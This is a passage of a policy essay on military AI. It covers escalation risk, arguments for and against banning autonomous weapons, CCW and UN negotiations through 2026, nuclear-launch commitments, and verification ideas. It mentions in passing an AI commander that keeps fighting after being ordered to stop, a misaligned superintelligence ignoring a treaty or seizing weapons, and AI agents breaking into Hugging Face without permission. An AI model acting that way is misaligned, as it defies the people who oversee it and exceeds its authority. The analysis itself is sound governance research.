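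In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz showed both versions to 117 members of the British Parliament. Support for crossing the red line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, although the MPs estimated the chance of a launch at about 39% in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or may have found it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

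In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects meaningful but modest. They also discuss how hard it would be for a real government to prove it had such a system, which is Fearon's problem of private information again. In the survey, intelligence agencies confirmed the system. A real government would be unlikely to show its enemy the source code, and it would be tempted to bluff, since a false claim brings some of the benefit without the risk.

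A more credible threat can make nuclear war more likely even if it makes the other side more cautious. Suppose NATO would cross the red line in 45% of such crises if Putin kept control, and in 36% if a machine did. If Putin would then launch 10% of the time and the machine 90%, the overall chance of a nuclear attack is 4.5% with Putin in control and 32.4% with the machine. On these figures, automation reduces the danger only if the machine is less than 1.25 times as likely to launch as Putin, and such a machine would add little to his threat. The figures also leave out false alarms, which could make the machine launch in the 64% of crises in which NATO had backed down.

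## Whether the fear supports a ban on autonomous weapons

Someone can believe that military AI will escalate wars beyond human control and still think a ban on autonomous weapons is the wrong response. Premise 5 is that a ban would prevent this escalation and weaker measures would not. Even Gubrud did not claim that much, since he thought a ban would be only part of the solution. Many campaigners also want a ban for reasons unrelated to escalation, and some of those reasons will weaken as the machines improve.

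### Four grounds for a ban

Campaigners usually appeal to the laws of war, human dignity, accountability and international security. Jones's (2021) list for the Future of Life Institute, *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, appeals to all four, though seven of the ten reasons are about security.

The laws of war require armed forces to attack only military targets, and to hold back if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Jones argues that autonomous weapons would have great difficulty following either rule. This is a good objection to today's machines, but Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped organise the institute's 2015 letter, predicts that people will eventually work out how to build ethical robots (*Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2018). He adds that hackers could still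 make these robots behave unethically, but that is a security problem, separate from whether a machine can recognise a civilian.

The Future of Life Institute suggested in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that making an autonomous weapon moral and lawful might be as hard as building AGI. If so, the human-level AI in premise 1 would also remove much of the legal objection to these weapons. It could even reverse the objection, because an army that kept using soldiers who were worse than machines at recognising civilians would be accepting avoidable deaths.

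Better aim does not affect the argument from dignity. Jones holds that algorithms cannot understand the value of a human life and so should never decide who dies. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM written after UN talks in 2016, proposes that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about people. This principle would allow an AI to decide if it ever became a moral agent, but someone who thinks that every person is owed a human decision would still object. Neither view gives much reason to stop two drone swarms from destroying each other, since this would not kill anyone at first.

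Accountability is harder to assess. Jones argues that if a weapon does something its operator could not have foreseen, it might be unfair to hold the operator responsible. Better machines make mistakes less often, but the remaining mistakes are harder to foresee, and there may be just as many of them. If the error rate falls from one attack in 100 to one in 10,000 while an army launches 100 times as many attacks, the number of mistakes stays the same. But governments could fix much of this problem without a ban by holding whoever deploys a weapon responsible for whatever it does. An article in Communications of the ACM proposes this for weapons that a ban exempts.

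The security argument is the most likely to get stronger as AI improves. The institute wrote that early autonomous weapons are dangerous because they are incompetent and later ones because they are competent. Commanders want to know how their own weapons will behave, but an enemy can exploit behavior it can predict. Rival armies therefore have a reason to build weapons that improvise, and more capable AI is better at improvising. Communications of the ACM likewise warns that greater intelligence can make a system more accurate at particular tasks but less predictable overall. A more capable machine might also be better at stopping escalation, so the danger will not necessarily grow.

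### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

Autonomous weapons could also lead to more wars even if they work perfectly. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) optimistically assumes that the weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war does. It still predicts more frequent wars, because a government that sends machines loses fewer soldiers and so faces less opposition at home.

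Autonomous weapons make it politically easier to invade a weak country, which may respond with terrorism or assassinations because it cannot inflict enough losses on the battlefield. They also make small clashes between equally strong countries more likely, and some of these could grow into larger wars. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse as the weapons improve, even if fewer civilians die. The danger does not require superhuman AI, and they consider it nearer than superintelligence because it depends on fewer assumptions about technology. They complain that it gets comparatively little attention.

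In this account, people choose the war and remain in charge of it, at least at the start. This danger differs from the one in premise 3, where machines raise the level of violence in ways no one chose. A ban on autonomous weapons would do little to stop people from choosing war, because an army of remotely piloted machines spares its owner's soldiers just as well. Altmann's 2005 proposal to ban all reusable armed vehicles without a crew would do more.

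Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ideally ban weapons that make lethal decisions without a person directly involved at the moment of firing. But they think the time for discussing full bans is passing, so they recommend that states use autonomous weapons only where a substantial number of their own soldiers are also fighting. In RAND's wargame, however, escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and only machines were in danger. Having soldiers on the battlefield may make a government slower to start a war but quicker to widen it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

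### Why campaigners talk about crude machines

"It is stupid AI that I fear currently," Walsh writes, meaning machines given the right to make life-or-death decisions before they are capable enough. He says that he and thousands of his colleagues are not worried about the Terminator. The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* similarly says that the call for a ban does not depend on whether robots ever become sentient.

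Campaigners also have a tactical reason to leave superintelligence out of their case for a ban. According to Communications of the ACM, some participants in the 2016 talks kept saying that autonomous weapons depended on advanced AI and were a distant, speculative possibility, which mostly confused the debate. A case based on superintelligence would give governments a reason to wait until it arrived.

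Noel Sharkey, a Sheffield roboticist who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has taken this position for many years. The Register (2008) quoted him as saying that people should worry about "dumb automatic machines" rather than super-intelligent robots. In Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he complained that the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction". When AI experts and public figures later warned that AI might cause human extinction, he replied in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one".

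Yet Sharkey has described runaway escalation in vivid detail. In his 2020 article for Scientific American, he imagines thousands of autonomous tanks on Russia's border with Europe in 2040. One shoots down an airliner because of a sensor fault. NATO's machines respond in less than ten seconds, and within three minutes hundreds of jets are fighting over Russian and European cities. After 22 minutes, tanks are fast approaching Helsinki, Kyiv and four other capitals. Jamming has cut all communication with the weapons, and leaders with access to nuclear weapons cannot work out how the war began.

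The ground war in this scenario is too fast. A tank at 70 kilometres an hour covers about 26 kilometres in 22 minutes, and Helsinki is more than 150 kilometres from Russia. The air war is more plausible, but machines that could keep fighting across a continent without contact with their commanders would be much more capable than the dumb machines Sharkey warned about in 2008. Sharkey accepts that a war between machines could escape human control. He rejects only the idea that superintelligence is needed for this or poses a threat of its own.

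In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) defend fear as a guide to policy. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people can more easily agree on which evils to avoid than on which goods to pursue. Imagining the worst outcome therefore helps them see what they need to protect. Kritski and Almeida point out that fear of nuclear catastrophe built public support for arms control. But they too distance themselves from "the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity" and worry about what people will do with advanced AI.

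Fear can put a subject on the agenda, but it does not determine the remedy. A general who imagines the worst may picture enemy machines destroying the country's air force in an afternoon and conclude that the country needs autonomous weapons of its own. Anyone applying Jonas's method would have to compare that disaster with uncontrolled escalation, which requires some estimate of how likely each one is.

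### A rehearsal for governing advanced AI

The institute wrote its 2020 post for people who worried about superintelligence but had little interest in autonomous weapons. It argued that both involve arms races, secrecy, national governments and machines that people cannot fully predict. Rival powers would have to cooperate to prevent a disastrous race to build AGI, and the institutions for that are unlikely to appear quickly or from scratch. Existing bodies that govern civilian AI tend to exclude military questions because this makes agreement easier. The institute considered autonomous weapons the easiest subject on which military powers could practise cooperating, since the public and most AI researchers dislike them and few companies profit from the kinds that a treaty might prohibit.

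One sceptical reader replied that the aim was to develop AGI safely, not to ban it, so a ban on autonomous weapons would waste a chance to practise building dangerous systems well. The post's author answered that armed forces could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems. The reader's objection is also weaker now that some people want to ban superintelligence. The reader also doubted that the landmine treaty had taught anyone much about governing AI. The author thought the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison.

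Another reader pointed out that states in a prisoner's dilemma may all know that they would be better off cooperating and still fail to do so. The author agreed. Other critics thought that AGI might well come from companies building scientific or commercial products, in which case a weapons treaty would be the wrong preparation for controlling it. In July 2026, Kritski and Almeida observed that there was still no global control on autonomous weapons. If these weapons really are the easiest kind of AI to agree on, that is discouraging for the harder kinds.

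The institute also argued that even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war could outweigh the lives saved by replacing soldiers with machines. If the machines save M lives but raise the probability of a nuclear war that would kill N people from p to q, they do more harm than good when (q − p)N is greater than M. The sceptical reader estimated that automation might save 650,000 lives over three decades, a quarter of those who would otherwise die in wars involving states. If a nuclear war would kill four billion people, the machines do net harm if they raise its probability over those decades by more than about one in 6,000.

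This increase is tiny, but the calculation also works for a decrease. If the machines lowered the probability by one in 6,000, they would save twice as many lives as the reader estimated. The reader thought that incidents that kill fewer people might be less likely to escalate. The institute has therefore shown that the effect on nuclear war matters far more than the soldiers' lives, but the arithmetic cannot show whether that effect is good or bad.

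### What a ban would cover

A ban on every weapon that is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition would clearly apply to a cheap drone that picks its own targets. In 2016, according to Communications of the ACM, the British delegation insisted that autonomy meant nearly human abilities. A ban using that definition would leave the drone legal.

The article also shows that crude autonomous weapons are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. A walking robot might carry explosives to a military post by satellite navigation and arrive after the post has become a makeshift hospital. Much the same error can happen with a cruise missile, so a ban on crude machines may also cover weapons that states already own in large numbers.

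The ban would not apply to a superhuman adviser whose recommendations an officer approves. A stricter rule proposed in Communications of the ACM would require a person to authorise each attack as it happens, but an officer who approves every recommendation would also satisfy that rule. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human-in-the-loop" increasingly means someone who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why.

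A treaty could require officers to review each target for longer. If the United States and Israel had spent an hour on each of the roughly 1,000 targets they struck on the first day of the Iran war, they would have needed 125 officers working eight hours each. That is feasible for planned strikes on fixed targets, and an hour might have been enough to spot the school in Minab. But it would not enable an officer to judge a strategy that no human could have devised. Defining meaningful human control as a full understanding of the reasons for an attack would therefore rule out even excellent superhuman advice, while accepting a general idea of those reasons would permit nearly everything.

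Autonomous cyber agents would probably also fall outside the ban. The Pentagon's directive excludes them, and both the institute's post and Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat cyber warfare as a separate subject. Yet a cyberattack can be as fast as any swarm, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no permission to do so. States could add cyber agents to a treaty, but they would have to distinguish attacks from spying, and the same break-in can serve both purposes.

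Nearly every state would agree to ban automated nuclear launch, according to Communications of the ACM, but a badly worded ban on autonomous weapons might miss this most dangerous case. Suppose a program launches missiles when its sensors report an attack, and officers chose the target cities years earlier. The Pentagon's definitions could class the program as semi-autonomous because it chooses when to launch but not what to hit. The principle that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions would cover it.

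A ban on autonomous weapons would address only part of the fear. It could help most in preventing a flash war between armed swarms, if it did not exempt too many automatic defences. It would also leave a disobedient AI with fewer machines to command. It would do least about the most intelligent systems, because they are more likely to plan, advise or hack than to be weapons themselves.

The easiest ban to agree on would do even less to address the fear. The institute would start by banning small, cheap drones designed to kill people, partly because they give major powers relatively little military advantage. This ban might save many people from terrorists and dictators. But if the drones matter so little to major powers, banning them will not do much to keep a war between those powers under control.

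### When others do not comply

Opponents object that a ban restrains only the states that obey it. *Global, selective, or both?* (2026) reports that the US National Security Commission on AI argued that the United States should not give up autonomous weapons while its enemies kept theirs. An article in *Communications of the ACM* argues for a ban on the similar ground that even if the leading military powers sincerely intend to keep their own weapons under control, they cannot ensure that anyone else will.

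The institute's post says that no one serious is proposing that one side disarm alone, since a treaty would apply to all its members. Walsh adds that chemical weapons are cheap and easy to make, yet states have banned them. Countries that comply have other military, economic and diplomatic means to deter cheating, so they do not keep chemical weapons for that purpose. The Conversation also notes that 46 million landmines have been destroyed since they were banned.

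These comparisons work best for weapons that are not decisive. Poison gas is of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, and a state with a strong air force can punish an enemy that uses it. In the delegation game, cheating with such a weapon brings only a small gain. An AI commander that won most of its battles would bring a large gain, and a state that had just lost its air force could not easily punish the cheater. As the machines improve, the security argument for a ban grows stronger, but so does the temptation to break it. States therefore have a reason to agree on a ban early, while they would give up little by keeping to it. But an early agreement would not remove the later temptation, especially since, as Communications of the ACM notes, a few lines of code may be all that separates a lethal robot from a non-lethal one.

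### Measures aimed at the fear itself

In its 2020 post, the institute doubted that anything less than an international agreement would make much difference. But an agreement does not have to be about autonomous weapons. Three narrower measures would apply to the same four machines as follows:

| Machine | Ban on autonomous weapons | Human control of nuclear launch | Limits on AI in command | Halt to superintelligence |
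|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple drone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Superhuman adviser | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Autonomous cyber agent | Probably not | No | Possibly | Only if superintelligent |
| Automated nuclear launch | Depends on the wording | Yes | Yes | No |

For most autonomous weapons, some other measure is at least as suitable as a ban. It is therefore wrong to treat everything short of a ban as weaker, as in premise 5.

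A rule that a person must decide on any nuclear launch is the easiest to defend, at least for states that are sure of their second-strike capability. In the United States, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to require this in 2023. But the person also needs time and independent evidence. Sharkey writes in Scientific American that people who think for less than a minute tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress their doubts. A president who has a few minutes to decide and no evidence except an AI's warning might just accept it. The rule also does nothing to stop a conventional war from escalating to the point where a leader considers a nuclear launch.

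Limits on AI in command would address the fear of a superhuman adviser more directly than a ban on autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to state which military tasks machines may take over and with how much supervision. They also want independent observers to be allowed into the command centres that run autonomous weapons. They urge researchers to resist the use of large general-purpose models in weapons, because these models would make it easier for machines to fight without people.

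A government could also require an assessment by officers who had not seen the AI's advice before any attack on a new country or a new kind of target. This would take hours, but such decisions seldom have to be made in seconds. The main weakness is that a rival could not see whether the officers were following the rule, and a government losing a war might abandon it.

A halt to superintelligence would cover unarmed systems as well as armed ones, which matters because a hostile superintelligence might seize weapons that people had kept from it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide limit on the computing power used for advanced AI, an agency to enforce it, and protection for whistleblowers. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a draft treaty that would keep AI well short of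 superintelligence while preserving AI's other benefits.

A halt to superintelligence would barely affect crude drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the V-Bat, a military drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, needs a computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second. American export controls on AI chips at the time applied only to chips capable of at least 4,800 trillion, 48 times as much. A limit low enough to stop such drones would also restrict many ordinary electronic devices. The halt and a ban on autonomous weapons would therefore address mostly different dangers, so someone worried about both dangers would need both measures.

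The most ambitious proposal is to reduce the rivalry that makes states hand decisions to machines. In *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper (2020) proposes that states formally end the practice of declaring war, settle existing conflicts, and agree not to attack a country because it is developing superintelligence. The treaty Draper has drafted with Elias Carayannis and others would take effect once 40 members of the United Nations had ratified it. They have also drafted a companion treaty against cyberweapons and weapons based on AGI or superintelligence.

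They also hope the treaty would influence the AI. A superintelligence that read it might see it as evidence that humanity wanted peace, and hesitate to wage war even if its owners ordered it to. This would work only if the AI already cared what humanity wanted. A misaligned system could understand the treaty and ignore it, and a perfectly obedient one would still follow its owners' orders.

Draper concedes that the treaty cannot deal with non-state groups. It might not restrain states either, since members of the United Nations have already promised not to use force against each other's territory and still fight wars. Its advantage over the other measures is that it addresses the rivalry in premise 2. But states that trusted each other enough to sign such a treaty and keep to it would already feel much less pressure from that rivalry.

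## What proposed rules cover and where negotiations stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. The treaty has separate protocols that each ban or restrict one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Much of the dispute has been over which machines a new protocol would cover. Some governments have limited the term "autonomous", or a possible ban, to machines close to the ones people fear most.

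### Definitions that wait for a smarter machine

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides these weapons into unacceptable ones, which states might ban, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. A weapon is clearly unacceptable only if it has all five of these traits: it is lethal, works without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns by itself until its abilities exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, as long as people can suspend it at any time.

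China listed the same five traits in 2018, and Lawfare described that version as very narrow. Gerald Mako argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that requiring all five at once excludes many of the weapons China is developing. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) notes that China's offer to ban fully autonomous weapons covered only their use. The Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day China made the offer.

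The criticism is fair, since hardly any army would want a weapon with all five traits. A landmine has roughly the first four, but it does not learn. The superhuman AI commander would also escape the ban. It might learn beyond all expectations and keep fighting when ordered to stop, but it would choose its targets carefully, so it would lack the fourth trait, indiscriminate effect. The swarms in a flash war would also be acceptable on paper, because their owners could recall them if they had time.

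Some Chinese delegates have told researchers that they don't consider the definition narrow, because they expect weapons without any human oversight to appear soon, especially in the United States. A weapon is also easier to ban before anyone depends on it. China's paper cites the protocol on blinding lasers, agreed in 1995, before such lasers were common. But that protocol covered a specific device that armies could have bought, and did not require it to have several other unlikely features.

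British military doctrine from 2011 counted a system as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Unlike China's list, this definition would have covered a superhuman AI commander, but it left out every autonomous weapon that existed, including those that could fight a flash war. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as out of step with those of most other governments, and Britain has since stopped using it.

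### Prohibiting some weapons and restricting the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes rules for autonomous weapons that apply regardless of how intelligent the weapons are. It wants to prohibit those that target people and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude objects like bridges, which become targets only because of how an army uses them. Since 2021, it has also called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and for limits on how long, where and on what scale the rest may operate.

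More than 40 states have backed this two-tier approach by putting their names to the *Working paper* (2025) from Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland. They include France and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons.

The ICRC's rules have a large advantage over China's because they would apply to weapons that armies can build now. But they are less suited to preventing escalation. Warships, radars and missile launchers are military by nature, so the rules would still let autonomous weapons attack them, and these are the targets whose loss is most likely to widen a crisis. The limits on time, area and scale would do more to contain a conflict, though the ICRC proposes them mainly to protect civilians and soldiers.

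### What the experts agreed in September

A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss the elements of a possible agreement. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained several rules that could also have slowed escalation. It prohibited using a weapon if commanders could not anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. States were supposed to limit how many attacks a weapon could carry out on its own. They were also supposed to ensure that it could not significantly change its mission without human involvement, even by learning during the operation. People had to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it had to disable itself.

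The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. In *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 compared the report with a draft from June and found that it no longer included the limit on the number of attacks, the rule against changing the mission without human approval, the prohibition on weapons with effects that commanders cannot anticipate and limit, or the requirement that states be able to predict, trace and explain what their weapons did.

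Israel had objected that the laws of war require attackers to make a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack, but do not require them to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States considered the prohibition redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria replied that the wording had been in the draft for a long time without objection. Hankyoreh 21 reports a similar exchange over predictability, in which Türkiye called absolute predictability unrealistic for systems that learn and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for that.

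Pakistan's answer is good, because a commander can know how far a weapon will go and how often it will fire without predicting its every move. The American objection has some legal merit, but a general duty to obey the law doesn't require an engineer to limit a drone to three attacks. Such a limit could end an exchange between two swarms even if every shot was lawful.

The report still requires "control and human judgement" and includes measures on risk and accountability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report does not fully reflect the progress made but is enough to begin negotiations.

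The report also contains a working definition, which Aurel Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent. Like the Pentagon, he also distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by officers from a type of target.

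On this reading, a remotely piloted drone is an autonomous weapon if its software can also choose targets, even if nobody has ever switched that function on. The definition may also cover some AI advisers. Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", whereas now they only have to operate together. A network of sensors and analysis programs that can supply an autonomous weapon with targets might therefore count as part of it. An adviser whose proposals always go to an officer would still fall outside the definition. It is also unclear whether the definition, which refers to "loss of life", covers a swarm built only to destroy other drones, since it might never kill anyone.

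Escalation is almost absent from these texts. The December 2025 draft does not mention it; the closest it comes is a request that states reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". In its 2022 paper, China hoped that military AI would help prevent "escalation of unintended conflicts", but none of the five traits concerns this. China's *Working paper* (2025) mentions escalating conflicts only as background. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 listed escalation as a concern in its preamble, which imposes no duties.

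States created the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to deal with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or hit civilians indiscriminately, so its experts ask whether each attack is lawful. This test can miss escalation, because a war can grow through a series of lawful attacks.

### A vote in New York and a compromise in Geneva

On October 29, 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. According to the Lieber Institute, 156 states had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, and China had abstained. Because "an instrument" can mean either a binding treaty or voluntary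 guidelines, a state could vote in favour without wanting a treaty.

CCW members met in Geneva from November 16 for a review conference, held about every five years. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject, had proposed that they finish a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted one within a year. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Russia had also said at a September meeting that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

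The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but members will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, Jurist reports. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, and campaigners described the result as the lowest common denominator, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

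The CCW group previously had a mandate only to formulate elements of a possible agreement, so drafting one is progress. But any member can still prevent the text from becoming a protocol in 2028, and the CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003. Besides the United States and Russia, another obstacle is Türkiye, which said in September that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding agreement.

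During the conference, campaigners announced that 98 states support a legally binding instrument. Jurist reports the same number of states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, a looser standard.

These states could write a treaty without the others. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned in March that some might do so if the CCW failed, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in 1997, after the CCW had agreed only on restrictions. Such a treaty could be stricter and might discourage companies and smaller armies from building the weapons. It would do much less to prevent escalation between major powers, because the United States and Russia, two of the states whose machines people most fear, would probably stay out. Even members might leave if they felt threatened, as several European countries recently left the landmine treaty because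 of Russia.

### What nuclear powers have promised

Nuclear-armed states have gone further in endorsing human control over nuclear weapons than over autonomous weapons in general. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping people in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the United States and China had said so together.

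The 2024 statement is narrower than the 2022 commitments. A president who ordered a launch on an AI's warning alone would still comply with it, because a human would have made the decision. The 2022 commitments include the word "informing", which at least raises the question of whether people have checked the warning. None of these promises is a treaty or provides for inspections. Russia was not part of either statement. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker had to take the last step, so even this system might satisfy a promise of human control.

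Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America reported that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this. Taken literally, it would rule out ship guns that shoot down missiles by themselves, which neither country is likely to give up. Without a text, officials on each side can decide for themselves what "involved" means, and neither government could easily show that the other had broken the agreement.

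### How to check a promise about software

Inspectors can count missiles and measure warships, but a weapon's autonomy depends on software. States are unlikely to let inspectors read the code, and could change it with an update after the inspectors leave. In September, Türkiye said for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

The experts' definition avoids part of this problem. Under it, a weapon is autonomous if it is capable of choosing targets, so inspectors do not need to know which mode it was in. But most modern military drones could probably acquire that capability through an update. A ban that took this into account would have to include remotely piloted drones, as Altmann proposed in 2005. Armies now depend on those drones far more than they did then.

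Altmann and Sauer suggest checking the attack instead of the weapon. Their idea is a "glass box", a tamper-resistant counterpart to the flight recorder in an aircraft. It would work roughly like this:

1. During an attack, the box records what the operator saw, which commands the operator gave, and when.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code called a hash. Changing even one frame of the video would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the code.
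3. The state keeps the record secret but immediately sends the code to an international organisation.
4. If someone later disputes the attack, inspectors ask for the record, compute its code again and compare the two.

If the codes match, the state has not altered the record since it sent the code. The state reveals its methods only for the attacks that inspectors ask about, and never has to hand over its software. Inspectors could also learn something about the quality of human control from the times in the record. An officer who approved 60 targets in two minutes, for example, had an average of two seconds for each, regardless of what the rules required.

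A matching code does not prove that the original record was honest. A state could film an officer pressing a button connected to nothing. It could also fail to record an attack, so inspectors would need independent evidence of attacks, such as debris or satellite pictures. Because the audit might come a year after the attack, it will do little to deter a government that believes its survival depends on the next ten minutes.

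Glass boxes might be more useful for explaining accidents. When a model in Payne's nuclear games had an accident, its opponent treated the accident as deliberate. A government whose drone had attacked by mistake could release the record within hours and let the other side check it against the code. This would be better evidence than an apology, though a suspicious rival might still think the government had staged the accident.

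Someone has to design these recorders and try to break them. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers should help lead arms control, and verification is where they have the most to contribute. Scientists played a similar role in the Cold War, when experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were harder to tell apart from earthquakes. Governments that want to limit military AI could likewise begin with behaviour that outsiders can observe.

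### Rules for encounters between machines

Radar can measure the distance between two swarms without anyone inspecting their software. If drones on both sides fly straight at each other at 50 metres a second, the gap closes by 100 metres a second, so five minutes' warning requires 30 kilometres of separation. The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea is about four kilometres wide, which would give about 40 seconds. To get five minutes, each side would have to keep its swarms 13 kilometres back from the edge of the zone.

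Altmann and Sauer doubt that states would accept such limits. Their doubt is probably justified for a front line in wartime, but less so for a tense border in peacetime, where each side also gains protection against a surprise attack. A violation would be visible at once, but it might look like the start of an attack, so the rule would need an agreed response short of firing, such as a warning signal and a withdrawal.

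The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea offers a model for rules on autonomous systems. It required American and Soviet ships to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming their guns. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss violations. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, along with areas that such systems would not enter and markings to identify uncrewed vehicles. Programmers could write rules like these into the machines, and a state would not have to reveal how its machines choose targets. But the rules would cover only encounters in peacetime and crises, and neither side would expect the other to keep following them once a war had started.

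Hotlines are too slow to stop an exchange that lasts ten seconds, though they can help leaders decide afterwards what it meant. They also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. Governments could agree on an automatic signal that told both sides' systems to pause, which would be fast enough. However, a side that was losing could send the signal to gain time, and each side would worry that the other had found a way to fake it.

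These measures would restrict states much less than a ban, and states can adopt several of them without agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons. They would help most in fast encounters between simple machines. But an AI commander could obey every rule about distances and signals and still choose a strategy that widened the war.
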